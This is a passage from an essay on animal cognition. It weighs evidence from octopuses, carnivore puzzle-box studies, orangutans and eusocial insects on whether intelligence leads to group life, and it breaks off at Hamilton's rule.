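Many octopuses live for only a year or two, and most have a single breeding period. In shallow-water species, a female typically starts to decline soon after she lays her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, according to Caldwell, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus*. Until then she guards the eggs and runs the tips of her arms through them, presumably to keep them clean. In many species, the hatchlings drift away in the open water. An octopus therefore has no parent to learn from and no family group to join.

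Guarding eggs is not biological altruism, because it raises the mother's reproductive success. It could still reflect a final value, if she wants the eggs to be safe for their own sake. When Caldwell and colleagues found brooding females away from their eggs, the females usually went straight back and kept an arm on the eggs until the observers left. But a fixed response to eggs would produce the same behaviour. Any concern the mother does have has no chance to develop into a relationship with her young.

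Cannibalism also makes company risky. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found records of at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of 79 cephalopod species. The true number is probably higher, because most of the other species had no data. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues describe octopuses as anti-social "as a rule", since they hunt alone, may fight when they meet and sometimes eat one another.

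### How a solitary animal could evolve a large brain

If social life did not favour large brains in octopuses, something else must have. One proposal came out of a mathematical model that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had designed mainly with humans and other primates in mind. It has three key assumptions:

1. Larger brains are costly, because they need more calories and take longer to develop.
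2. Larger brains can store and manage more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid predators.
3. Useful knowledge helps an animal to survive or to have more offspring.

The first assumption favours small brains, while the second and third together favour large ones. Evolution should therefore enlarge the brain until the disadvantages of further growth outweigh the benefit of the extra knowledge. That point depends on the habitat. Knowledge is more useful where a well-informed animal can get much more food than an ignorant one, so the benefit of a bigger brain can outweigh its disadvantages there.

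A toy version, much simpler than the published model, makes the point clearer. Suppose that a brain of size *b* costs *b* to run and brings a benefit of *r*√*b*, where *r* is higher in habitats that reward knowledge. The net benefit is then

> *r*√*b* − *b*

which is greatest when *b* = *r*²/4. If the habitat becomes twice as rewarding, the best brain size quadruples, without any change in the number of companions.

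In the full model, animals can acquire knowledge by themselves or learn it from others. Evolution favours heavy reliance on others only if animals can copy accurately relative to how well they learn alone. Under most of the conditions that Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated, the animals learned mainly alone. Large brains still evolved in these animals where the habitat was rewarding enough, which the researchers had not expected. They call this solitary route to large brains the asocial brain hypothesis. Under other conditions, the model produces a social route, including a narrow path to humanlike reliance on culture.

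The hypothesis makes several predictions about animals that learn alone. Brains should be larger in complex, calorie-rich habitats, and species with larger brains should have a wider range of behaviours. Their youth should not be much longer, because learning by trial and error is slow and an animal without teachers has to start using what it knows. The link between brain size and social life should be weak, absent or negative. This last prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, since only a clear positive link would contradict it.

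### Brain size in 79 species

Muthukrishna, Mather and six colleagues preregistered these predictions and tested them on cephalopods in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They included every species for which they could find comparable measurements of adult brains, and searched 3,933 papers for information on 115 variables. Only habitat, depth and sociality had complete data. They classed a species as gregarious if its members usually or always live in schools.

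The researchers used Bayesian regression models, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. The models allowed for body size (measured as the length of the mantle, the part of the body that holds most of the organs), the resemblance expected between related species, and how much research each species had attracted. The researchers expressed brain volume on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations. For example, an estimate of 0.58 for the seafloor means that species living on or near it had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger on this scale than open-water species of the same mantle length. Under the model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies within the interval.

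| Possible influence on brain size | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor rather than in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary, squid and cuttlefish only | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |
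| More kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| More kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| More foraging behaviours | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| More defensive behaviours | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

The seafloor and minimum-depth results fit the hypothesis if shallow water and the seafloor are richer and more complex habitats. That is a reasonable generalisation, but the researchers did not measure calories directly. Sociality had no clear effect. The negative estimate makes a large positive effect of schooling unlikely, but it does not establish that solitary species have larger brains, because the interval includes zero.

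This is weaker evidence against the social brain hypothesis than it may seem, because a squid can live in a school without having any lasting relationships to keep track of. Researchers have described few schools well enough to know whether their members have such relationships. Schooling also occurs only among squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so shared ancestry again makes the number of independent tests much smaller than 79. None of the octopuses in the sample counted as gregarious, so the study could not compare social octopuses with solitary ones.

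The researchers also tried a middle category for 11 species that gather occasionally or tolerate others nearby. These had somewhat larger brains than the solitary species (estimate 0.37, interval −0.02 to 0.79). The category is small and mixed, so this is only weak evidence, but it is the only result in the study that suggests a link between large brains and getting along with others.

A more serious problem is that brain size matters here only as a stand-in for intelligence, and nobody has yet shown that it is a good one in cephalopods. Under the hypothesis, species with larger brains should have a wider range of behaviours, but the study found no sign of this. Missing data may explain the result, since a species that few people have watched will appear to have few behaviours. For abilities such as long-term memory and classical conditioning, the study found records for only seven or eight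 species.

The sample also covers only about a tenth of the roughly 820 living species, and for most of the sampled species the brain measurement came from a single animal. Adding the extra measurements available for 36 species made little difference. Larger brains were associated with a later maximum age at maturity but not with a later minimum age, and the data for both were poor.

The researchers also discuss three ways the link with habitat could have arisen. Rich habitats may favour large brains, as in the model, large-brained species may be better at moving into rich habitats, or habitat may affect some other trait that evolves together with the brain. They say that their findings are not causal, so the word "explain" in their title is too strong. An older ecological account, which *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* calls the Packard scenario after the zoologist Andrew Packard, puts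 more weight on danger and competition. The ancestors of octopuses and squid lost the protection of an outer shell, and then had to hide from fish, hunt them and compete with them for food.

In LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026), Muthukrishna says that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence". He is probably right, mainly because octopuses solve problems and don't live in organised groups. That would be true whatever the study's regression had shown about the seafloor. The study and its model add a plausible account of how such an animal could evolve.

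### Crowded octopuses in Jervis Bay

Some octopuses interact much more than their reputation suggests. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues left cameras on the seabed in Jervis Bay, Australia, where gloomy octopuses live in unusually dense groups. In 21 hours of video from 2015, about ten octopuses had 1,543 interactions, an average of 73 an hour. These included fights, matings and cases where one octopus reached towards another and the other reacted.

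The octopuses also threw things. An octopus would gather shells, silt or algae in its arms, bring its siphon (the tube through which it squirts water) underneath, and release the material as it squirted. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues counted 102 throws, 17 of which hit another octopus. About half of the throws followed an interaction, and many of the others happened during den cleaning.

Some hits were probably deliberate. Octopuses usually threw material from between their two front arms, and 11 of those 84 throws hit another octopus. When they released it to one side instead, 6 of 14 throws did. In footage from 2016, a female threw material ten times after a male in the next den had repeatedly tried to mate with her, and five of the throws hit him. He ducked four times, the last two before she had released anything. However, no octopus that was hit threw anything back.

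An animal that anticipates its neighbour's next move is paying attention to it. But the octopuses at this site don't seem to have come together for company. Food is plentiful there, while good shelter nearby appears scarce. The octopuses make their dens in a bed of scallop shells. Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Octopus engineering, intentional and inadvertent*, think the bed built up as individual octopuses carried food home. If so, the octopuses may have made room for others without wanting neighbours.

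Octopuses don't necessarily become friendlier as they get to know each other, either. Caldwell and colleagues cite work on common octopuses in which familiar animals fought less but also avoided each other more. This is a kind of tolerance, and it makes sense for animals that can injure or eat each other.

### A pair that shared a den

The larger Pacific striped octopus comes closest to having a social life that looks friendly. Earlier observers reported groups of up to 40 with dens within a metre of one another, and pairs that lived together. Caldwell and colleagues kept 24 adults in captivity between 2012 and 2014 to test these reports. They let four male–female pairs share a tank, and one pair sometimes shared a den. At least four times, this pair stayed in the den together for more than three days, each at its own opening, and mated daily.

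This pair also appeared to share food. After the female caught prey, the male approached and pressed his mouth against hers with the food between them, and they stayed like that for five to ten minutes. Females of this species can keep eating, mating and laying eggs for months, instead of declining soon after they start laying.

The pair may have stayed together for simpler reasons than enjoying each other's company. By staying close, the male got food and frequent chances to mate. The female may have tolerated him because driving him away would have been more trouble. An octopus that sought out its partner when it could get neither food nor mating would be better evidence that it enjoyed the company. Caldwell and colleagues did not test this, and they say that nobody has designed observations to check whether the species forms pair bonds. When they housed two females together, the larger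 one began eating her own eggs, so they soon had to separate the females.

Den sharing is easier to interpret if the animals have a choice. In *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues (2020) studied whether this small tropical species prefers shared dens to solitude, and how this depends on sex, crowding and the number of dens available. The term "social tolerance" is apt because an octopus that lets another into its den is tolerating company, whether or not it wants it.

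### Hunting with fish

The most impressive cooperation by octopuses is with other species. Day octopuses often hunt alongside several kinds of reef fish, and biologists used to think that the fish only followed the octopus to catch whatever it disturbed. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 of these hunts in the Red Sea and reconstructed each animal's path in three dimensions. They recorded how often others followed an animal that moved off, and how often that animal turned back because another had stayed put.

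Goatfish, especially blue goatfish, led the way most often. The octopus brought others back by staying put more often than any of the fish did. In effect, the goatfish explored and offered options, and the octopus decided whether and when to take them up. The fish need the octopus because its arms can reach into crevices and drive out prey that the fish can't reach.

The octopus seems to benefit too. It hunts by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or piece of coral to trap whatever is underneath. Octopuses hunting alone did this an average of 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for 4.6 seconds each time, while those hunting with blue goatfish did it 2.4 times, for 13.8 seconds each time. Multiplying these averages gives roughly the same total time, so the main difference is that octopuses hunting with goatfish made fewer brief, speculative attempts. Sampaio and colleagues could not see what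 the octopuses caught, but in a separate field experiment, octopuses spent longer over structures that contained food, and fish had already attacked about 95 per cent of the structures the octopuses covered.

Octopuses also punched fish, most often blacktip groupers, which tend to wait for others to find prey. Punching was less common when blue goatfish were present and when the group was covering more ground. Sampaio and colleagues interpret punching as a way to control partners that contribute little.

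This is flexible cooperation, and the octopus seems to respond differently to different partners. But everything Sampaio and colleagues observed makes sense if the octopus values the fish only as a means of finding food. It follows useful fish and hits useless ones, and it could do both without caring what happens to a goatfish after the hunt. The octopus may care anyway, but the hunts provide no evidence that it does.

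### Learning by watching

In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn from one another. They trained some common octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball and let untrained octopuses watch from a neighbouring tank. When the watchers later had to choose, they tended to attack the same ball as the octopus they had watched. *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* lists this among the reasons people credit the species with "vertebrate-like" abilities.

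Critics soon questioned the result. An attack may only draw the watcher's attention to one of the balls, without teaching it what to do with the ball. The result was also puzzling because a solitary animal would rarely use an ability to learn from others. But an octopus that takes cues from fish that are hunting could use the same general skill to learn from another octopus, without having evolved a special ability to do so.

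Even if the 1992 result is correct, it is about how octopuses get information, and an animal can learn a great deal by watching others without wanting their company.

### Octopuses on ecstasy

The most famous evidence that octopuses have a hidden capacity for social behaviour comes from Edsinger and Dölen's *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* (2018). They gave MDMA (ecstasy) to four California two-spot octopuses. Each could move freely between three chambers, one containing an object and another containing a male octopus in a perforated plastic container. After taking the drug, the octopuses spent more time in the male's chamber than they had before, and they touched his container with more of their undersides. Edsinger and Dölen noted that octopuses suspend their aggression during mating, and suggested that the animals have brain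 mechanisms for social behaviour but suppress them the rest of the time.

The experiment had a very small sample, only four octopuses, and no control group. Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) point out in a commentary that no octopuses received a placebo between the two trials. Three of the four had also been in an earlier experiment with the same arena. Edsinger and Dölen used those animals' last trial from that experiment as the "before" measurement in the drug experiment, without saying so in the paper.

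The order of events, rather than MDMA, could therefore explain the result. The three octopuses met an unfamiliar female and then the male on one day, and met the male again the next day after taking MDMA. They may have lost interest in other octopuses during the first day and recovered it overnight, or they may have learned that an octopus in a container could not hurt them. The extra touching does not rule out these explanations, because octopuses also explore inanimate objects with their arms and undersides.

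Edsinger and Dölen also found that the part of the serotonin transporter that MDMA binds to is similar in octopuses and humans. Serotonin is a chemical messenger that affects social behaviour in many animals. The similarity doesn't depend on the behavioural experiment, but it shows only that the drug could act on an octopus's brain. If MDMA does make octopuses more sociable, that is evidence of a capacity they don't normally use. For the convergence claim to hold, intelligent animals would have to want company without the drug.

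### Which step do octopuses count against?

Octopuses are strong evidence that intelligence does not have to lead to group life. The exceptions in Jervis Bay and among striped octopuses show that not all octopuses are asocial, but crowding and den sharing fall far short of an organised society. Octopuses are also unlikely to be solitary only because they have had too little time to become social, since their lineage is well over a hundred million years old.

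If intelligence leads to group life, some octopuses should have become social after they became clever. The larger Pacific striped octopus may be a partial example, but nobody has shown that it is cleverer than its solitary relatives. In Jervis Bay, food and shelter seem enough to explain why octopuses crowd together. The best evidence that intelligence does lead to group life is that tolerant cephalopods have slightly larger brains, a finding based on 11 species.

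A defender of the convergence claim could reply that intelligence leads to group life only when animals live long enough to benefit from lasting relationships, or when parents raise their young. Octopuses usually do neither, so they don't count against this narrower claim. They are also only one exception to a general tendency.

The later steps are mostly untested. Octopuses have too little group life to show whether it leads to cooperation. Their hunts with fish show that an animal can cooperate without first becoming social with its own kind, and that it can work with other species without any sign of caring about them. To find out whether an octopus ever values a partner for its own sake, researchers would have to offer a well-fed octopus the company of a familiar goatfish or den mate, with no food or chance to mate, and see whether it still came.

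## Do solitary carnivores solve problems as well as social ones?

Octopuses show that a mostly solitary animal can be clever, but biologists have no strongly social octopus to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether living alone limited their intelligence. Carnivores allow that comparison. Here, "carnivore" means any member of the mammalian order Carnivora, which includes cats, dogs, bears, hyenas, raccoons, weasels and mongooses, even those that eat mostly plants.

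Closely related carnivores can live very differently. Lions live in prides of up to 21 females, whereas leopards, in the same genus, are solitary (Sakai, Arsznov and colleagues 2016, *Big Cat Coalitions*). Hyenas vary even more. Spotted hyenas live in groups of up to 130, brown hyenas in small clans and striped hyenas mostly alone, although all three share an ancestor that lived about 11 million years ago (Holekamp and Benson-Amram 2017, *The evolution of intelligence in mammalian carnivores*). Because such close relatives share much of their anatomy, a difference in how well they solve problems is more plausibly due to their way of life than a difference between an octopus and a crow would be.

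### A latched box in nine zoos

The broadest experiment took place in nine North American zoos between 2007 and 2009. The team, which included Holekamp and Benson-Amram, gave each animal a steel mesh box containing the food its keepers said it liked best. The animal could see and smell the food but had to slide a bolt sideways to open the door and reach it. Each animal worked alone in its own enclosure after 24 hours without food, usually for three trials of up to 30 minutes each. Species lighter than about 22 kilograms mostly got a half-size box.

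Of 140 animals from 39 species, 49 opened the box (the 2017 review gives slightly different totals). The table leaves out two families that had only four animals each.

| Family | Tested | Opened the box |
|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Raccoons and relatives | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| Weasels and relatives | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Cats | 52 | 15 (29%) |
| Hyenas | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Dogs | 25 | 6 (24%) |
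| Mongooses | 5 | 0 |

Animals that succeeded got faster with practice, so they were probably learning how the latch worked rather than forcing the box open. Species with larger brains for their body size did better (p = 0.013; below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant). Group size made no detectable difference (p = 0.79). Banded mongooses, which live in groups averaging about 24, did no better than black bears or wolverines, which live alone.

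The experiment could still have missed a large effect of group size, because a high p-value doesn't show that there is no effect. The best estimate was that each extra group member slightly lowered the odds of success, but at the upper end of the 95 per cent interval, ten more companions would multiply the odds of opening the box by about seven. The team also compared all social species with all solitary ones and got a p-value of 0.99, but the interval around the estimated difference was too wide for the comparison to be informative.

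The mongooses' failure also means little. If each of the five had the average animal's 35 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about 12 per cent of the time, and other mongooses have opened puzzle boxes. The bears' success is harder to attribute to luck. At the average rate, nine or more of 13 bears would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time, although such a result is less surprising because we picked the best of nine families. The experiment doesn't settle whether living in groups helps carnivores solve problems, but it is good evidence that solitary carnivores can solve them.

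### Lions and hyenas against leopards and tigers

Borrego and Gaines (2016), in *Social carnivores outperform asocial carnivores on an innovative problem*, got a different result with a similar test. They gave a puzzle box to two social species, lions and spotted hyenas, and two solitary ones, leopards and tigers. The social species succeeded more often and spent significantly longer working on the box, and the individuals that persisted were more likely to open it. Borrego and Gaines concluded that group life favours better general thinking, not just better social skills.

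The experiment compared only four species, regardless of how many animals took part. If success had nothing to do with social life, the two social species would still take the top two places one time in six. Lions are also the only one of the three big cats in the experiment that live in groups, so the comparison among cats can't separate the effect of group living from the effects of other traits particular to lions.

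Solitary and social carnivores also differ in how they hunt. Johnson-Ulrich, Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp (2022) point out in *Natural conditions and adaptive functions of problem-solving in the Carnivora* that leopards and tigers rely mainly on ambush, whereas lions also stalk and chase their prey, and that lions and spotted hyenas both hunt cooperatively. An animal that hunts by long effort may be more inclined to keep working at a puzzle box. Wolves are much better than dogs at opening these boxes, apparently because they are more motivated to explore them, and one explanation is that hunting requires more persistence than scavenging. According to Goldman, in *Lions are the Brainiest of the Big Cats*, Borrego accepts that habitat and diet could also affect how intelligence evolves.

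Brain measurements don't clearly favour lions either. Sakai and colleagues scanned 75 skulls from 13 cat species and found no significant link between social life and brain size after adjusting for skull size. They also compared the front part of the brain, which includes areas involved in social behaviour, in lions, leopards, pumas and cheetahs. This region was proportionately largest in lions, but not significantly larger than in solitary leopards. It was smallest in cheetahs, whose males often live in small groups.

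### Can both results be right?

Differences in persistence might explain why the two experiments disagree. The statistical model in the zoo study controlled for how long each animal worked on the box. If living in groups makes carnivores try for longer, and trying for longer makes them more likely to open the box, then social animals would succeed more often, as Borrego and Gaines found. But that advantage would disappear in a model that compares animals that spent the same time trying.

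But this can't be the whole explanation. The zoo team also fitted a model with group size as the only predictor, and it was barely better than a model with no predictors. If group life had a strong effect through persistence, the group-size model should have been clearly better, unless there were too few animals to reveal the effect.

The choice of species probably matters as well. Within a family, the social species may do better than the solitary ones, even though the families that do best overall are mostly solitary. Hyenas fit this pattern. Two of the spotted hyenas in the zoo study opened the box, and none of the three striped hyenas did, but this is weak evidence because the study had only seven hyenas in total. Bears, raccoons and many of the weasel family could still outperform hyenas for other reasons, such as nimble paws or a varied diet.

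*Exploring Innovation and Behavioral Flexibility in Captive Carnivores* (O'Connor, 2024) reports the largest newer test. It used a box with three doors, one opened by pushing, one by pulling a rope and one by pulling the door down. The 67 animals came from 17 species, but 61 of them were cats. Social species were more persistent (p = 0.002), which agrees with Borrego and Gaines, but they were not significantly quicker to open the box (p = 0.16).

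O'Connor's figures add up to 11 of 15 animals from social species opening at least one door, compared with 22 of 52 from solitary species. Most of this gap comes from counting cheetahs as solitary, as O'Connor did, because all six failed. Five of the six were males, which often live in groups, and Sakai and colleagues counted cheetahs as social. If we do the same, the totals become 11 of 21 for social species and 22 of 46 for solitary ones, which is almost no difference. The most successful species with more than two animals was the puma, a solitary cat also known as the cougar or mountain lion, with eight of nine opening at least one door.

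O'Connor's data also appear to contain a mix-up. The table of species measurements lists the white-nosed coati, a slim relative of the raccoon, at 163 kilograms and the Sumatran tiger at 18 kilograms. If the analysis used these figures, they could have distorted the result for persistence, because the model also adjusted for body mass.

### What a puzzle box measures

An animal's score on a problem-solving test can depend heavily on things other than intelligence. When Holekamp and Benson-Amram's group put a latched box in front of 62 wild spotted hyenas in Kenya, nine opened it. In a captive colony in California, 14 of 19 did. Both groups are the same species, so the gap can't reflect an evolved difference in ability. The captive hyenas were used to man-made metal objects and had fewer demands on their time. A comparison between species can go wrong in the same way if, for example, lions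 in zoos get more toys than leopards do.

Temperament matters too. In *Scaredy-cats don't succeed* (O'Connor and Vonk, 2022), zookeepers rated the personalities of 52 cats from 13 species. Cats rated as more fearful and aggressive, or more cautious, were less likely to solve a puzzle box. A solitary animal has nobody to help it recover from an injury, so it may have good reason to be wary of strange objects. That caution would lower its score without making it less able to learn.

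Researchers disagree about how much persistence contributes. *In what sense are dogs special*, a review of dog cognition, mentions that researchers who tested meerkats doubted whether their tasks measured thinking rather than persistence. But persistence alone didn't lead to success among the wild hyenas, according to Live Science's *Captive Hyenas Beat Wild Peers in Puzzle Solving*. The successful hyenas tried a wider range of actions, such as biting, flipping or pushing the box. Trying new actions is closer to intelligence as defined here than repeating the same one.

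The scores reflect more than chance. In *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts*, Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick (2020) found that the same hyenas tended to do well on different occasions. But boldness could explain this, since a consistently bold hyena would also score consistently.

Boxes that open in several ways are more informative, because an animal that has learned one solution has to find another when the researchers lock the first. O'Connor, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring innovative problem-solving in African lions (Panthera leo) and snow leopards*, tested six lions and nine snow leopards with a box of this kind. The table shows their results alongside those that Johnson-Ulrich, Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp collected for other captive carnivores.

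| Species | Usual way of life | Tested | Found at least one solution | Found every solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted hyena | Groups | 10 | 8 | 4 (of four solutions) |
| Brown bear | Alone | 7 | 6 | 3 (of four solutions) |
| Raccoon | Mostly alone | 20 | 13 | 7 (of three solutions) |
| Lion | Groups | 6 | 5 | 1 (of three solutions) |
| Snow leopard | Alone | 9 | 4 | 0 (of three solutions) |

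Brown bears, which live alone, did about as well as spotted hyenas, which have some of the most complicated societies of any carnivore. Lions were more likely than snow leopards to open at least one door, but three of the four snow leopards that opened one found a second, compared with two of the five lions. These samples are far too small to rank the species. The lions and snow leopards also reappear in O'Connor's larger study, so they don't count as separate evidence.

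### Raccoons in a backyard, bears in a zoo

Most of these animals lived in captivity, where they had regular meals and little to do. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, Stanton, Cooley-Ackermann and colleagues (2024) tested wild raccoons in Laramie, Wyoming. They caught raccoons, put a small electronic tag under each one's skin, and released them. At night they set out plywood boxes with 24 small food compartments, and an antenna around each box recorded which raccoons were there.

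In the first version of the box, every compartment had the same sliding bolt, and 8 of 35 raccoons learned to open it. The second version had four kinds of latch, and 7 of 31 raccoons learned to open more than one. Three of those seven had failed with the first box, and apparently succeeded with the second because one of its latches was easier and gave them a way to start. A raccoon named Willowherb took more than 31 seconds to open her first door in 2016 but less than five seconds in 2017, so she seems to have remembered the latch for a year.

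About a quarter of the wild raccoons solved a box, compared with 65 per cent in an earlier captive study. The rest may also have been able to, but many took food from compartments that another raccoon had already opened, which is easier. This also shows that city raccoons are less solitary than usually described. They gather where people leave food, and Stanton and colleagues note that nobody knows much about how this is changing their social behaviour.

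Another recent experiment concerns raccoons' motives rather than their abilities. Lloyd (2026), in *This adorable footage shows how some animals solve puzzles purely for fun*, describes raccoons that were given a clear plastic box with a marshmallow inside and several ways to open it. After eating the marshmallow, they often went on to open the other mechanisms. UBC Science's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026) presents this as possible evidence of curiosity. The behavior resembles that of the raccoon that keeps fiddling with containers it knows to be empty, and so seems to treat finding out as a final value. But a raccoon that has just found a marshmallow might expect another, so the result is weaker evidence of curiosity than the headlines imply. Lloyd also describes chimpanzees at Whipsnade Zoo that kept moving objects through a maze of pipes even when these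 were dice instead of nuts. If both results reflect curiosity, this final value can develop in both a very social species and a mostly solitary one.

Bears have done well on some tests and poorly on others. Chambers and O’Hara (2023), in *Problem-Solving and Spontaneous Tool-Using Ability in European Brown Bears (Ursus arctos arctos)*, gave 17 captive brown bears two problems. One was a latched box much like those in the American zoos. The bears mostly learned by trial and error, although two young ones seem to have understood that the latch opened the door. For the other, they hung food out of reach and provided tree stumps. Some bears climbed on a stump that was already under the food, but none set up a stump that was lying on its side. The bears usually got the food by other methods, so they had little need for a tool.

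The latched box may also suit bears unusually well, because wild grizzlies break open logs to get at insects. But bears also succeed at a task without latches. Popular Science's *Bears can count, take selfies, use tools, recognize supermodels* reports that Jennifer Vonk and a colleague trained black bears to use a touchscreen and choose the larger or smaller of two sets of dots, even when the dots were moving. Together, the tests are good evidence that bears are intelligent in the sense used here, though not that they match apes.

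### Good at society, ordinary with latches

Group life may improve social skills without making animals better at anything else, as the tests on lemurs suggested. Among carnivores, spotted hyenas have had their social skills studied most. Holekamp and Benson-Amram list many abilities that hyenas share with monkeys such as baboons. Hyenas recognise one another by their calls, make up after fights and learn their rank in the clan in much the same way as young monkeys do. They also know about relationships between other hyenas. After a fight, a hyena is more likely than usual to attack its opponent's relatives, and it picks them over other low-ranking animals unrelated to the opponent. Hyenas have passed every test of social ability in which researchers compared them with monkeys.

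Spotted hyenas are good but not exceptional at solving non-social problems, and bears do at least as well. Holekamp and Benson-Amram conclude that general intelligence in carnivores probably did not evolve as a by-product of social skill. This is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. They have decades of observations of hyenas' social skills, but their evidence about general intelligence comes mostly from brain size and from tests with one kind of latch, which might not reveal all of a hyena's general abilities.

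According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, general intelligence evolved to help animals cope with new or unpredictable conditions. This would explain clever solitary animals, but a later test did not support it. The 2022 review by Johnson-Ulrich and colleagues reports that hyenas in and around cities, where conditions should be newest, were significantly worse at solving problems than hyenas in natural habitats. Food may be easy to find in a city. The reviewers think the challenge of finding and catching food explains the results better than the cognitive buffer hypothesis does.

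Living in a group can also help an animal solve problems during its own lifetime, without any evolved difference in intelligence. In the test Goldman describes, 11 of 12 lions learned to pull a rope that released meat from a hanging box. Seven worked it out alone, and the other four succeeded only after researchers paired them with a lion that could already do it. Coyotes and narrow-striped mongooses also do much better after watching another animal. As of 2022, nobody had tested whether solitary carnivores can learn this way, although octopuses apparently can.

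Lions cooperate less well than one might expect. In another experiment, pairs of lions had to pull two latches at the same time to open a box. They opened it but showed no sign of coordinating their efforts.

### How solitary is a solitary carnivore?

Solitary carnivores are not necessarily asocial, and almost all begin life in company. Brown bear cubs typically stay for two or three years with their mother, who feeds and protects them while they learn where to find food. Carnivore species whose young stay with their mother longer after weaning tend to have larger brains. This may be because the young have more time to learn from her, or because large brains take longer to develop. Either way, a bear is a poor example of a mind that develops without social life. Some writers also trace concern for others to parental care.

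Weasels are a better example. They grow up very quickly and live alone except when mating, yet they have some of the largest brains of any carnivore relative to body size. Holekamp and Benson-Amram consider them a serious problem for theories that connect intelligence with social life or learning from others. But this case depends mostly on brain size, because researchers have tested weasels' abilities much less than those of bears.

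Adult carnivores can have more complicated relationships than their reputation suggests. Pumas, for example, seem to share kills sometimes, and may do so more readily with pumas that have shared with them before. If so, a puma probably has to recognise other individuals and treat them according to their past meetings.

This possibility complicates the puzzle-box results. Pumas did better than lions in O'Connor's study, which seems to show that a solitary cat can be at least as clever as a social one. But if pumas keep track of who has shared with them, they also face some of the social demands that are supposed to favour intelligence. They still count against the idea that intelligence leads animals to live in groups, but they would be much weaker evidence that a clever animal can do without social relationships.

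Sharing wouldn't show that pumas value each other's company or welfare, either. A puma can't eat a whole elk at once, so it loses little by letting another puma feed, and it risks injury by driving the other away. If the favour is likely to be returned later, sharing benefits the puma that made the kill. Valuing sharing only as a means to these benefits would be enough to explain the behaviour.

Chambers and O'Hara wanted to test each zoo bear alone but usually could not, because many keepers expected that separating bears that lived together would make them anxious. These bears would mostly live alone in the wild. They may have become attached to their companions, or they may just dislike disruption to their routine. If they are attached, bears can value company in a way that their natural life rarely brings out, and their solitary habits are weaker evidence about their values than the argument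 from animals requires.

### Orangutans and the problem of social ancestors

Orangutans are probably the most intelligent mammals that live mostly alone. Some wild orangutans in Sumatra make tools from sticks to extract insects and seeds, and captive ones do about as well as other great apes on many tests. Adults usually forage alone because the fruit they eat is too scattered to feed a group. Even so, a young orangutan spends seven years or more with its mother, adults know their neighbours, and orangutans in zoos can live together.

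The more serious objection to using orangutans as an example is their ancestry. Most monkeys and apes live in groups, and their common ancestors almost certainly did too, although nobody knows exactly how the last common ancestor of the great apes lived. Group life may therefore have helped produce the intelligence that orangutans now use alone. A species can keep an ability, as whales have kept breathing air, long after the conditions that favoured it have gone.

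Orangutans are weak evidence that intelligence can evolve without social life, because their intelligence may have a social origin. They are also weak evidence that an intelligent animal can lack social values, because they may have inherited those values along with the intelligence. But they remain good evidence against the claim that intelligence leads to group life. If their ancestors were already clever and lived in groups, the orangutan lineage moved away from group life despite its intelligence.

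The objection applies less to bears and most cats, because most carnivores are solitary and the first ones probably were too. No evidence suggests that bears evolved their intelligence in groups and later became solitary. But bears and cats are mammals, and young mammals depend on their mother's milk. A solitary mammal has therefore inherited at least the ability to form one close relationship, and perhaps the motives that go with it. An octopus that hatches after its mother has died has no such relationship, and its last common ancestor with mammals lived long before milk evolved. Octopuses are therefore a clearer test than bears of whether intelligence brings social values, although bears are easier to compare with social relatives.

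## What do ants and bees show about cooperation without much intelligence?

Ants and bees seem to be the reverse of octopuses and bears. Their colonies cooperate more closely than any troop of monkeys, yet a honeybee has at most about a million neurons, compared with an octopus's 500 million. If animals with such small brains can cooperate this closely, something other than intelligence must be producing the cooperation.

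### Life in a colony

*Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception of a social continuum* lists the three features that make an insect society eusocial: generations overlap, members care for the young together, and many members are temporarily or permanently sterile. Termites, honeybees, bumblebees, some wasps and nearly all ants live this way, and so does at least one mammal, the naked mole-rat. In most species of bee and wasp, however, females nest alone.

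In a honeybee colony, one queen lays nearly all the eggs and her daughters, the workers, do almost everything else. Young workers look after the brood, and older ones leave the hive to forage. Some ant species divide the work further, with workers of different sizes and shapes doing different jobs. In *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024) connect this specialisation with bigger colonies.

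Workers also die for their colonies. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in the skin, and she fatally injures herself pulling away. In the Bornean ant *Colobopsis explodens*, workers attacked by other insects can rupture their own bodies and cover the attacker in sticky fluid. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, a few workers stay outside each evening to hide the nest entrance with sand, and most of them are dead by the next day.

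### Hamilton's rule

Sterile workers puzzled Darwin, because an animal with no offspring can't pass on its tendency to help. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A worker's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes her help them can spread through their offspring. Natural selection favours the help when

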